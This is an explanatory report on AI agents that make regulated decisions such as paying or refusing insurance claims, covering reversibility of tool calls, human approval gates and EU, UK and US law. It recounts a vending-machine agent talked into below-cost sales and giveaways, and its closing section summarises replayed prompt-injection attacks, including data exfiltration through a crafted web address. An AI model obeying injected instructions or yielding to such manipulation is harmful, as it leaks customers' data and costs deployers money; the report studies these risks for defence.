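# Regulated decisions made by AI agents: irreversible actions, untrusted input and human approval

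## What an AI agent does when it handles a regulated decision

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, that carries out a task over several steps by using tools to read or change outside systems. Companies and public bodies have begun to use agents for decisions that the law regulates, such as whether to renew a prescription, pay an insurance claim or grant a loan. This is risky because many of the steps are hard to undo, such as sending a payment or a letter, and because much of what the agent reads comes from people who stand to gain from the outcome. Organisations usually have a person approve what the agent proposes, but how much that helps depends a good deal on the point in the agent's work at which the person reviews it.

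### The loop

An agent's work starts with an instruction, such as to settle household claims according to a set of rules. The deployer, the organisation that uses the agent and is responsible for what it does, often writes one instruction for thousands of cases. Software gives the model the instruction and a list of tools. The model then produces text, some of which takes the form of a tool call, a request to an outside system to read a file, send a letter or make a payment. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model reads. The model reads all of that text again, including the new result, and produces the next call. This repeats until the model produces a final answer or the software stops it.

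So the insurer's instruction and the claimant's invoice end up in the same text, which is very important for security.

An agent's tools determine what it can do. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, sorts tools by their effect on the world: perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent. A model that can only look up policies might misread one, but it cannot pay anybody. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also defines agents by their tools. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) counts any AI system as an agent if it has tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues), a survey of 30 widely used products, has a stricter definition. It requires an agent to reliably manage at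 least three tool calls without help and to be able to change things on a computer as well as read them.

### Why a wrong tool call is worse than a wrong answer

Staufer and colleagues note that chatbots often cause harm through users who act on their outputs, while agents can cause it directly. Suppose a claims handler asks a chatbot whether a policy covers burst pipes, and the chatbot wrongly answers no. The handler may know better, look up the policy or ask a colleague before the customer is affected. If an agent reaches the same wrong conclusion and calls the tool that sends letters, the customer receives a refusal without a person having to act on the mistake first.

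The loop also turns an agent's early mistakes into later inputs. If the agent writes "not covered" into the claim file at step four, it will read that entry at step nine with nothing to mark it as a guess.

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) recounts how Anthropic had Claude run an office vending machine, choosing stock and setting prices. Claude found suppliers competently enough, but it sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them, and the machine lost money over the month. Anthropic later tried again with better models and a second agent acting as chief executive. Results in its own offices improved a lot, but at the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters the same system lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. Because the agent could set prices itself, and not just talk about them as a chatbot would, its concessions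 cost real money and benefited the people who talked it into them.

### Decisions, actions and inputs

A *regulated decision* is a decision about a person or firm where the law sets who may make it, the grounds for making it, or the reasons, records or right of appeal that must accompany it. Renewing a prescription is one, because the law limits who may prescribe. An *adverse decision* is a regulated decision that goes against the person concerned, such as a bank's refusal of a loan.

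An *irreversible action* is one whose effects the deployer cannot undo with the powers and records it has. Sending an email to a customer is irreversible because the sender has no control over the customer's inbox. Whether an action is irreversible depends on the deployer's position as much as on the action itself. Deleting a database, for example, is irreversible only if the deployer has no backup.

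*Untrusted input* is any content the agent reads that someone other than the deployer or the instructing user could have written or altered. A repair invoice that a claimant uploads is untrusted even if every figure on it is accurate, because the claimant could have altered it. Untrusted input can contain text that the model mistakes for an instruction (prompt injection), or it can misstate the facts.

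An *approval gate* is a point at which software holds an action until an authorised person, the *reviewer*, approves it. For example, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which operates websites for its user, needs the user's input before it checks out the items in a cart, according to the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry.

*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026), a paper on agents in regulated settings, rates an agent's autonomy and agency separately. Autonomy is how much the agent does without a person, from carrying out single commands up to running alone while someone watches. Agency is what the agent can reach, from drafting text, through pending records that a caseworker can still edit, up to final submissions and payments. Reversibility belongs on the agency scale. A reviewer's approval can lower the chance that an insurer makes a wrong payment, but it doesn't make the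 money any easier to recover once it has been paid.

### An insurance claim

This report uses one invented insurance claim as an example throughout. A pipe bursts in a policyholder's kitchen, and she fills in a claim form on the insurer's website and uploads photographs of the damage and a repair firm's invoice for €4,000. The insurer's AI agent reads all of this, looks up the policy, decides the claim, and then either pays by bank transfer or sends a refusal letter.

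| Step | Where the material comes from | Regulated decision? | Hard to undo? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the claim form and photographs | The claimant | No | No |
| Read the repair invoice | The repair firm, by way of the claimant | No | No |
| Look up the policy and earlier claims | The insurer's own records | No | No |
| Decide to pay, pay part or refuse | All of the above | Yes | Not yet |
| Pay the claimant | The decision | Carries out the decision | Yes |
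| Send a refusal letter | The decision | Communicates an adverse decision | Yes |

Everything the agent learns about the damage comes from or through the claimant. The insurer's records can show whether the policy covers burst pipes, but not whether a pipe burst. This is normal in insurance, and human claims handlers face the same limitation.

If the agent pays a false claim, the insurer has to recover the money from someone who may not want to return it. Refusing a valid claim harms the policyholder, who still has a water-damaged kitchen to repair. The insurer can reverse the refusal and apologize, but by then the policyholder may have borrowed money for the repair or given up on the claim. Because a decision can be partly reversible, the table's yes and no answers are only a first approximation.

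Legally, the decision is the most important step, but while it exists only as an entry in the insurer's system, the insurer can change it without harming anyone. Problems start when the agent goes straight on to the next call.

### Recommending, deciding and executing

When an agent only recommends, a person makes the decision. Allianz uses this approach in Australia for small claims for food that spoils when a storm cuts the power. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes seven specialised agents. One plans the work and one monitors data security. Four others check the policy, compare the claim with weather records, look for signs of fraud and calculate the amount. The last writes a summary for a human claims professional, who makes the payment decision. In the company's example, a customer loses AUD 250 worth of food in a 20-hour outage, and the agents have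 the file ready for the claims professional in under five minutes. An Allianz executive promised that "payout decisions are never automated". A later account, Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* from March 2026, emphasises a narrower check, in which experienced handlers deal with potential rejections. It is a little unclear from the two accounts whether a person still confirms every payout.

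An agent that only decides chooses the outcome and leaves someone else to carry it out. In the kitchen case, it would mark the claim as refused, and the letter would go out with the next morning's post. The insurer has made a regulated decision, with whatever duties come with that, but a supervisor who opens the file that evening can still change it before the policyholder hears anything.

An agent that decides and executes closes that gap. The American insurer Lemonade states in its annual report for 2025 that its claims bot, AI Jim, pays claims in as little as two seconds. Lemonade automated roughly 55% of its claims from start to finish, processing them instantly or almost instantly. The bot passes claims to human experts (escalation) when it has no authority to settle them or when something about them raises concern. In 2025, Allianz put fully automated processing at 49.7% of its pet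 insurance claims in Germany.

AI Jim is older than today's language-model agents, and the claims process that Allianz describes is closer to a fixed pipeline, in which software extracts the text of an invoice and models compare the date and policy number with the insurer's records. The figures still show that insurers already let machines decide and pay claims at scale, whether or not those machines are agents. Most of the automated outcomes are probably payments, since both companies send doubtful claims to people. Refusals that no person has seen are probably rarer, though it is hard to tell how rare.

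Safin and Balta consider practical deployment hardest where high autonomy is combined with final actions that are hard to undo. That seems right for their own example, complicated filings and procurement, but insurers began deploying such systems some time ago for small claims under a clear policy.

### How common consequential actions are

Programming was still by far the largest use of agents in early 2026. It made up nearly half of the 998,481 tool calls that Anthropic sampled from its public API, through which other companies' software uses Claude. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval.

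The 0.8% figure understates how many cases involve an irreversible action, because it counts individual calls. If the insurer's agent makes twenty calls for each claim, nineteen to read documents and take notes and one to pay, then only 5% of its calls are irreversible, but every claim ends in an irreversible action. Long programming sessions, with their many file edits, pull the average down further, and Anthropic acknowledges that its sampling gives these sessions extra weight. Claude classified the calls and could not tell real actions from tests, so some of the financial trades in the sample may never have happened.

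Anthropic's researchers treat their estimate of human involvement as an upper bound because, when they checked by hand, they found that Claude had sometimes identified a human in the loop where there was none. Human involvement also fell as tasks got harder, from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones.

Stein studied the tools available to agents by collecting 177,436 that developers had published for the Model Context Protocol, the main open standard for connecting agents to other software. Action tools rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Most of them are for medium-stakes work, such as administering computer systems. Finance is the exception, with the number of published packages that can execute payments rising from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Medical tools mostly stop short of the regulated step; they process images,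 for instance, but do not authorise prescriptions. A download shows only that someone installed a tool, perhaps to try it out. The data also exclude tools that banks and hospitals build privately, which presumably include many of the most consequential ones.

Thirteen of the products that Staufer and colleagues documented at the end of 2025 were platforms on which businesses build their own agents. On six of them, an event such as a new email or a database change can start an agent that then runs with no human involvement. An insurer could build the kitchen-claim agent on such a platform, and it would largely be free to choose whether to include an approval gate.

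EIOPA (2026), the European insurance supervisor, surveyed 347 insurers in 25 countries and found that nearly two-thirds were using generative AI, mostly at the proof-of-concept stage. Of the 957 uses the survey identified, 84 involved agents, according to the law firm DLA Piper. Financial services firms as a whole are further along. Burges Salmon, another law firm, reports from a global survey that over half of firms were experimenting with agents and around 21% had moved beyond the pilot stage. Much of this use is still low-stakes. Some of the insurers' agents already in production are chatbots that give customers information about their claims, which can misinform a customer but cannot pay or refuse a claim.

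## What the law requires of a regulated decision

When the insurer's agent marks the kitchen claim as refused, it makes a decision that the law already regulates, though hardly any of the rules mention agents. The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose, does not define an agent, as Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Agents Under EU Law*. The duties apply to the decision whether or not an agent makes it. Someone with the authority to make the decision must make it, on grounds the law allows. The insurer must give true reasons, keep a record, involve a person in some cases and let the policyholder challenge the outcome. A polite, well-written refusal letter does not show that any of these duties have been met.

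### Which laws apply to the kitchen claim

If the policyholder lives in the EU, her main protection is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Refusing €4,000 under an insurance contract probably has such an effect, at least when it leaves someone with a wrecked kitchen.

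The AI Act applies alongside the GDPR but gives her much less. Its strictest duties cover high-risk systems, including those Annex III lists for deciding on public benefits, evaluating a person's creditworthiness, and assessing risk and setting prices for life and health insurance. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) excludes home insurance from the list. It also excludes claims management, even in health insurance, because checking whether a claim is valid differs from assessing a customer's risk or setting a price. A month earlier, Nannini and colleagues had classed customer-service agents as high-risk once a company integrates them into insurance decisions. On the Commission's reading, the agent handling her kitchen claim isn't high-risk, but one that refused her a bank loan for the repairs would be.

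Adding a human reviewer would not by itself take the bank's lending agent out of the high-risk class. The Commission classifies a system by its intended purpose and treats human involvement only as evidence for narrow exemptions, such as the one for preparatory tasks. It also assesses linked agents as one system, so the bank couldn't avoid the high-risk class by splitting a credit decision among five agents with modest jobs.

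The high-risk duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. For AI in regulated products, which could include a prescribing agent that counts as a medical device, the date is 2 August 2028. Systems already in use by the relevant date stay exempt until their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A bank therefore has some reason to launch its lending agent before December 2027. It's hard to say how long the exemption would last, because replacing the model inside an agent might count as a significant design change.

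### Who may decide

The law reserves some decisions, such as prescribing, for licensed people, and many American states also require claims adjusters to be licensed. An agent has no licence, so it must work under someone who has one, unless a regulator waives the requirement, as Utah did for a trial of prescription renewals. The risk is that an agent's technical permissions don't depend on anyone's legal authority. An agent that can write to the pharmacy's system can renew a prescription whether or not a doctor has looked at it.

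Several American states restrict health insurance refusals much more than approvals. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars AI tools from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may make that decision. Under the usual reading, software may still approve care. Texas bans automated systems from making such refusals, even in part, and Arizona requires a medical director to review each one individually.

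An agent can breach SB 1120 by modifying or delaying care, not only by refusing it. An agent that approves six sessions of physiotherapy when a doctor requested ten has modified the care, and one that asks for more documents three times in a row has arguably delayed it.

German data protection law makes a similar distinction for insurance in general. Section 37 of the Federal Data Protection Act lets an insurer fully automate the decision on a claim if the customer gets what they asked for. The insurer can automate a refusal only where binding fee rules govern payment for medical treatment, and the customer can then demand human intervention.

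The asymmetry lawmakers chose makes sense for insurance, because a mistaken refusal can leave a patient untreated, while a mistaken approval costs the insurer money, and the insurer saves money by refusing. But this reasoning assumes that approval is harmless to the person concerned. With prescriptions, approval is often the more dangerous mistake. Renewing a drug that now interacts with another one can injure the patient, while a refusal may only mean a call to the doctor.

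For a bank, too, an approved transfer is hard to reverse. The Bank of Thailand's 2025 policy on AI risk, as summarised in *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (Kang, 2026), requires human participation or oversight when AI is used to approve credit, new accounts, or deposits, withdrawals and transfers. "Oversight" may well mean less than a person confirming each transfer. Still, the Thai rule covers a weakness in the American and German laws, which let software approve claims alone even though approval is the outcome a fraudster wants.

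### Permitted grounds

The law limits when a company may automate a decision and which facts it may use. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, a company may leave a significant decision about a person entirely to software only if this is necessary for a contract with that person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. The company needs a further justification to use health data or other sensitive data.

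The EU's Court of Justice read Article 22 broadly in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21) in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that it only calculated scores and that the banks made the decisions. The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it. Otherwise an applicant might get an explanation from neither company, because the bank couldn't explain the score and the agency could say it had decided nothing. The Court also called Article 22 a prohibition in principle, so it binds companies even if no one objects.

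SCHUFA matters for agents that only recommend. Suppose the insurer buys its claims agent as a service from another company, and its handlers accept nearly every recommendation. By the logic of SCHUFA, the recommendation could already be the decision, and the vendor would share responsibility for it. It's less clear how far this reasoning applies to an agent that the insurer runs itself, since SCHUFA concerned two separate companies. With an in-house agent, the dispute would be about whether the handler had a real part in the decision.

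The UK loosened its version of the rule in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026. Companies may now automate most significant decisions on almost any ordinary legal basis, but they must tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Tighter restrictions remain for sensitive data. The European Commission proposed looser wording for the EU's Article 22 in November 2025, in a separate bill from the one that postponed the AI Act's duties.

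An American lender may not count an applicant's race, religion or sex against them. SB 1120 requires software to consider the patient's own medical history and circumstances, not just group data. Rules like these are fairly easy to check in conventional software because a scoring formula has a fixed set of inputs. An agent, however, chooses what to read as it works. It might open a correspondence folder to find a policy number and come across a letter about the policyholder's depression. The letter then becomes part of the text from which the model produces its decision. The insurer can instruct the agent to ignore such information, but it can't be sure that the instruction worked.

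The AI Act also covers input data. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must ensure that this data is relevant and sufficiently representative, but only to the extent that they control it. A bank controls its own account records but not the payslips an applicant submits, so the duty is weakest for the material that someone has a reason to falsify.

### True and specific reasons

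American credit law has the clearest rule on giving reasons for a decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses an application must normally notify the applicant within 30 days. The lender must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Citing "internal policy" or a failing score isn't enough. Under the regulation's official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered, even if the applicant wouldn't see why one of them matters.

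The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency behind Regulation B, explained in two circulars what this meant for AI. In 2022 it told lenders that using a complex algorithm did not excuse them from giving specific reasons. In 2023 it told them not to tick the nearest reason on a sample form if the form didn't list the real one. The CFPB withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The statute, the regulation and the commentary stayed in force, so the duty didn't change. But the withdrawal left applicants without a plain statement of how the regulator read the rule, and it may have made lenders less afraid of enforcement.

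These rules cover only credit, but state laws on unfair claims practices also require American insurers to explain why they refuse a claim. California's law requires the insurer to state the basis in the policy that it relied on.

In Europe, the Court of Justice reached a comparable position in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22) in February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A mathematical formula would not be enough, because hardly anyone could understand it. The Court suggested that a company could explain how much different personal data would have changed the result. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the material to a court or authority, which then weighs the company's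 interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation.

Suppose the agent refuses the kitchen claim and writes to the policyholder that her policy excludes gradual leaks and that her photographs show old water stains. The exclusion exists, and the photographs do show a stain. But the agent would still refuse the claim if someone edited out the stain, and would pay it if they instead removed a note about two earlier claims. The note did more to cause the refusal than the stain did, and the policyholder never hears about it.

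This can happen because the model writes a refusal letter by the same process as any other text, and that process tends to produce a plausible letter whatever led to the refusal. Claims handlers rationalise too, but it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision, as the European Commission's *AI Act* overview acknowledges. Asking the agent only produces another explanation of the same kind.

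The policyholder may be worse off than if she had received no reasons. She might pay a plumber to certify that the pipe burst suddenly, then lose her appeal because the note about earlier claims is still in the file. A reviewer who read the letter would probably miss the problem too, since each statement in it is accurate on its own.

The Court's suggestion in Dun & Bradstreet describes a reasonable test. The insurer can change one fact at a time, rerun the agent and see which changes alter the outcome. Because a model may produce different results from the same file, the insurer would have to run each version several times. Changing one fact at a time can also miss facts that matter in combination. Few insurers are likely to do this for every refusal, but they could do it for a sample, or whenever a customer contests the decision.

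The AI Act has its own right to an explanation, set out on the European Commission's *Article 86* page. When a deployer relies on a high-risk AI system for a decision that seriously affects someone, that person is entitled to a clear and meaningful account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. BEUC, the European consumer federation, had pushed for this right. It argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people who don't know why they were refused credit or insurance can't challenge unfair or mistaken decisions.

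Article 86 doesn't help with the kitchen claim, because the agent isn't high-risk. For loans, it has formally applied since August 2026, because the postponement to December 2027 covered a different chapter of the Act. But it depends on a high-risk classification whose rules don't apply yet, so probably nobody can make much use of it before December 2027.

AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, published an opinion piece predicting that the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act would have limited effect because the GDPR already provides a similar right. That seems correct for fully automated decisions, especially after the Dun & Bradstreet judgment. Article 86 should matter more where a person made the final decision based on an AI system's output, because the GDPR's right is weakest there.

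### A record of what happened

Regulation B requires lenders to keep consumer applications, and the information they used to evaluate them, for 25 months. Under Article 26 of the AI Act, deployers of high-risk systems will have to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. If a bank keeps its logs only for those six months, it could easily have deleted them by the time a customer who has complained to the bank and then to an ombudsman reaches court.

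The contents of the record matter as much as how long it is kept. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) proposes an auditable chain from the source data through the recommendation, decision and action to the effects, with an entry each time one agent hands work to another. For the kitchen claim, the insurer would need to keep the invoice as the agent read it, every tool call with its result, the model version, and a record of when the agent sent the letter. An ordinary claims file holds the invoice and the outcome. If the vendor has since retired the model, nobody can rerun the case to test the stated reasons.

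The agent's unmarked guesses also end up in the record, so a colleague who opens the claim file a month later may take "gradual leak confirmed" for an established fact.

### What counts as human involvement

Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions made *solely* by automated means, so companies have an incentive to say that a person was involved. Guidance from European data protection authorities says that a token gesture isn't enough, and that the person should have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view in 2023, in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated after its software flagged possible fraud. Uber said that employees had reviewed the cases, but the court wasn't persuaded that their part had been much more than symbolic.

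Other lawmakers have since written their own versions:

| Rule | What the person has to do | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Consider the case, with the authority and competence to change the outcome | In force |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Take a meaningful part in the decision; ministers may define this further | In force since February 2026 |
| California's automated-decision rules | Know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision | Compliance due by 1 January 2027 |
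| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Monitor a high-risk system and be able to override or stop it | Applies from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses |
| Bank of Thailand policy, as Kang describes it | Take part in or oversee approvals of credit, accounts and transfers | Issued in 2025 |

California's definition of human involvement is the most useful for anyone designing a review screen. If a loan officer sees only the words "refuse: insufficient income" and an OK button, the officer has nothing besides the output to analyse, so under California's rules a person hasn't been involved. The state's privacy agency wrote the rules for lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. It dropped insurance from an earlier draft, so the rules don't cover an insurance claim for a burst pipe.

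Real human involvement exempts a decision from the automated-decision provisions of the GDPR, the UK Act and the California rules. It gives no such exemption under the AI Act, where a lending agent remains high-risk however carefully a loan officer checks its work. All these definitions describe what a reviewer is able and supposed to do, not how often reviewers catch errors.

### Approval before an action and review after it

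According to the European Commission's *Article 14* text, the AI Act requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. People must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to the tendency to over-rely on it, override or reverse its output, and stop it. The Act does not require a person to approve each high-risk decision.

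The law requires people to confirm a result before anyone acts on it only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Two people must verify the match separately, with possible exceptions for police and border authorities. For a lending agent, it might be enough for a supervisor to watch a dashboard and check a sample of the previous day's decisions.

The power to reverse an output works well for a credit score, since the bank can restore the old one, but a supervisor can't simply take back a payment made by an agent. Stopping the agent can also go wrong. Article 14 calls for a stop that leaves the system in a safe state, but an agent that stops after paying a borrower and before recording the payment might pay again when it restarts.

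Existing law supports an argument for requiring approval before irreversible actions. Oversight has to be commensurate with the risk, and its stated aim is to prevent or minimise harm. Reviewing an irreversible action afterwards might prevent another mistake but won't undo the harm, so only a check beforehand would be commensurate.

The argument is strong for a large transfer, or for ending a benefit that pays someone's rent. It is much weaker for a small emergency payment, where waiting for a reviewer may harm the recipient more than an occasional mistake harms the payer. Article 14 also leaves the choice of measures largely to the provider, the company that develops the system. Since the article doesn't yet apply to the uses in Annex III, the courts have had little opportunity to define the limits of that choice.

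The GDPR's remedy also comes mostly after the decision. Where Article 22 allows an automated decision, the person can ask for human intervention, and in practice people ask after they receive the decision. If the insurer reverses its refusal after three weeks, the policyholder gets her €4,000, but she recovers the interest on any loan she needed in the meantime only if she can claim it separately.

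### A route of appeal

An agent can defeat a right of appeal through small clerical mistakes, such as leaving the paragraph about appeals out of the letter, sending the letter to an old address, or closing the claim because the customer hasn't replied within 14 days. Giving poor reasons for a decision also does harm, because people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court, according to the Austrian social affairs ministry's *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025).

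Federal rules for American employers' health plans require appeals to be heard by someone who neither made the original decision nor works under the person who did, and who gives that decision no deference. The drafters had people in mind, not an agent that refuses a claim and a second copy of the same model that hears the appeal. Two copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes when they read the same file, so the appeal would lack the independence that the rule is meant to secure, even though the insurer could say that the second copy had no memory of the first.

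Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, systems that handle complaints about decisions on loans, or on life and health insurance, fall outside the high-risk class as long as they don't evaluate creditworthiness again. A bank could therefore use a high-risk agent to refuse loans and a far less regulated one to answer the complaints.

California's rules encourage businesses to offer human appeals. A business must normally let people opt out of automated decisions, but in many cases it can avoid this by offering an appeal to a person with the authority to overturn the result. Colorado passed a broad AI Act in 2024 that included appeals with human review, then postponed it from February to June 2026. In May 2026 the legislature replaced it with a narrower law, SB 26-189, which applies from 1 January 2027. People who receive an adverse outcome will be able to get an explanation, correct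 wrong data and have a person reconsider the decision, to the extent that this is commercially reasonable. Companies that automated decisions to save on staff will presumably argue that human review is too expensive to meet that standard.

### Whether existing law is enough

The argument that existing law can handle agents is that the law is technology-neutral. Nannini and colleagues observe that an agent meets every element of the AI Act's definition of an AI system, which covers "varying levels of autonomy". Lawmakers chose a broad definition so that they wouldn't have to rewrite it whenever the technology changed. In this view, a provider should first list the agent's external actions, its data flows, the systems it connects to and the people it affects, then work out which laws each of them triggers. Regulation B is a simpler example because it applies however a lender makes its decisions.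 A bank has the same duty to give an applicant reasons whether it uses an agent or a committee.

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) criticizes the AI Act for overregulating and demanding too much of high-risk systems, and argues that the 2026 amendments were mostly cosmetic and only bought time.

Gardhouse and colleagues think the Act fits agents badly for a different reason. It assumes that a system has a definite boundary when a company deploys it, that its risks then stay fairly stable, and that everyone's role is clear. But an agent's risks change when the deployer connects a payment tool. If the model comes from one company, the tool from another and the instructions from a bank, each may have only part of the information needed to explain a bad payment. Gardhouse and colleagues also find the Act's oversight rules ill-suited to systems designed to run largely without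 human involvement.

Nannini and colleagues partly concede this, concluding that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in untraceable ways can't currently satisfy the Act's requirements. That could mean that the law doesn't fit agents, or that it rightly keeps such agents off the market. Companies that want to comply have had little help. As of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents. By October, only one of the harmonised technical standards, on quality management, had been published, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline.

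The duties seem to apply quite well to agents, but the Act covers too few decisions and its checks come too late. Lawmakers could fix much of that by extending the high-risk list to insurance claims and requiring prior approval for large irreversible payments. These changes would do less for the policyholder who received the misleading letter. The law already entitles her to the real reasons, but neither she nor the insurer can easily find out whether the agent gave them.

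## When an action can be undone and when it cannot

Legal remedies for a bad decision mostly come after it, so they work only to the extent that someone can still undo the agent's action. That often depends on details that are easy to miss, such as who else has opened a file since the agent acted. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, turned those details into three conditions and tested how recovery works on real software.

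### Three conditions for restoring the earlier state

Suppose the agent lowers the damage estimate in the claim file from €4,000 to €2,500. The insurer can undo this only if it has a full record of the file from before the change, either in a version history or in a copy that the software made beforehand. Whoever undoes the change must already have permission to restore the old figure without anyone else's help. The change cannot be undone if anyone outside the insurer has seen the new figure or acted on it.

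An audit log might meet only the condition about records. It shows that the estimate used to be €4,000, but a claims handler who can read the log may not be allowed to edit the file.

The condition about outsiders is probably the hardest to check. If the insurer's website lets customers follow their claims, the policyholder could see €2,500 a minute later and hire a cheaper plumber before the insurer restores the number.

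### Five classes of action

Waghmare and Sufi sort tool calls into five classes, from R0 for a call that changes nothing to R4 for one that nobody can undo. The examples here come from the kitchen claim.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing changed | Reading the repair invoice | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a recorded earlier state, before any outsider sees the change | Changing the estimate in a claim file that keeps old versions | Act, then notify someone |
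| R2, compensable | A known further step at a limited, predictable cost | Booking a surveyor who charges €50 for a cancellation | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or an unpredictable amount of effort | Paying €4,000 by bank transfer | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | No recovery or compensation exists | Sending the refusal letter | Never act alone |

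Each call has its own class, even when two calls use the same tool. An agent might use the same messaging tool to write to a colleague and to a customer, and only the message to the customer leaves the company. If a call has several effects, it takes the class of the worst one. A call that the software doesn't recognise counts as R4.

Some of the results look odd. An email confirming receipt of the claim is R4, while a €4,000 payment is probably only R3, because a bank or a court might get the money back. An insurer that followed the suggested rules literally would need a person to authorise the harmless email. Waghmare and Sufi don't intend the classes to measure how much damage an action does, so a deployer needs a separate scale for that.

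*Task-State Governance* (2026), a paper on agents that operate graphical interfaces, classifies actions as reversible, compensatable or irreversible. It ranks notifications and settlements in the opposite order from the table. It treats a mistaken notification as compensatable, because the sender can follow it with a cancellation, and a completed financial settlement as irreversible.

The disagreement is about what counts as repair. If the insurer sends a refusal by mistake and corrects it an hour later, the correction probably fixes nearly everything, although the policyholder still knows about the first letter. But if the letter contained another customer's medical records, a correction fixes nothing. Under either scheme, we can't classify a letter without knowing what is in it. Still, *Task-State Governance* is surely right that software shouldn't show people an undo button that hides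 the effects it can't reverse.

### How 536 tools divide

Waghmare and Sufi applied their classes to 536 tools on 20 Model Context Protocol servers, drafting the labels with help from AI. Of these tools, 333 (62%) change nothing, 31 are restorable, 18 are compensable, 39 are hard to recover from and 115 are irreversible. More than half of the 203 tools that change anything are therefore irreversible, and fewer than one in six allow exact restoration.

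This can be consistent with the 0.8% of actions that Anthropic judged irreversible, because that figure is a share of calls, and an agent may have a tool for deleting a database without ever using it. Waghmare and Sufi selected the tools deliberately, so the proportions might be quite different for an insurer's own systems.

Developers can already label tools on these servers to show, for example, whether a tool only reads data, can destroy something or reaches outside systems. For the 481 tools where a comparison was possible, Waghmare and Sufi translated these labels into their own classes and compared them with the classes they had assigned. The two differed for 118 tools, about a quarter. The developers' labels were stricter for 85 of them and laxer for 33. Ten tools that Waghmare and Sufi consider irreversible had a read-only label.

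Part of the gap arises because the developers' labels can't express a cancellation fee, so all 13 compensable tools in the comparison ended up in some other class. The gap would still matter to an insurer that required approval for everything from R2 upwards. If the insurer relied on the developers' labels, 20 tools that need approval under Waghmare and Sufi's labels would run without it, and the agent would stop for approval on 41 others that don't need it under those labels.

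Sufi, one of the two authors, reviewed 150 of the tools and rated 148, leaving out two payment tools for lack of evidence. Only 75 ratings (51%) matched the original list. This figure measures agreement, not accuracy. Nobody independent established the right answers, so a mismatch could be an error in the list, the review or both. For 139 of the ratings, Sufi approved an AI's proposals in batches, and at least one proposal was wrong because it overlooked an option that lets a search tool write a file.

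The sample also included all the restorable and compensable tools, which are rare and hard to classify. With each class weighted by its share of the full list, the same ratings would have matched about 74% of the time.

Of the 31 tools labelled restorable (R1) in the list, the review rated 30 as harder to undo. Differences across the review came partly from assumptions about who might see a change and who could carry out the recovery. R1 is the only class in which an agent may change something without approval, so an insurer should probably check that label most carefully.

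### Replaying recorded attacks

Waghmare and Sufi also went through 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, to see where their software would have stopped the agent for approval. The runs came from AgentDojo, which tests agents against prompt injection, and tau-squared-bench, which simulates customer service. In 949 of the runs, the benchmark had planted an attacker's instructions in material the agent read. The attack succeeded in 47 of those runs, and Waghmare and Sufi could link 29 of the 47 successes to a particular action.

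A simple rule requiring human approval before every change would have stopped 18 of the 29 actions, and a rule requiring it only before severe changes would have stopped nine. Waghmare and Sufi's software would have stopped all 29. Once the agent has read any data, the software treats every call that could send data out as irreversible, unless the destination is on an approved list. That includes opening a web page, because an attacker can get the agent to request a web address that contains a customer's account number. The attacker's server then receives the number, even though the agent appears only to be reading.

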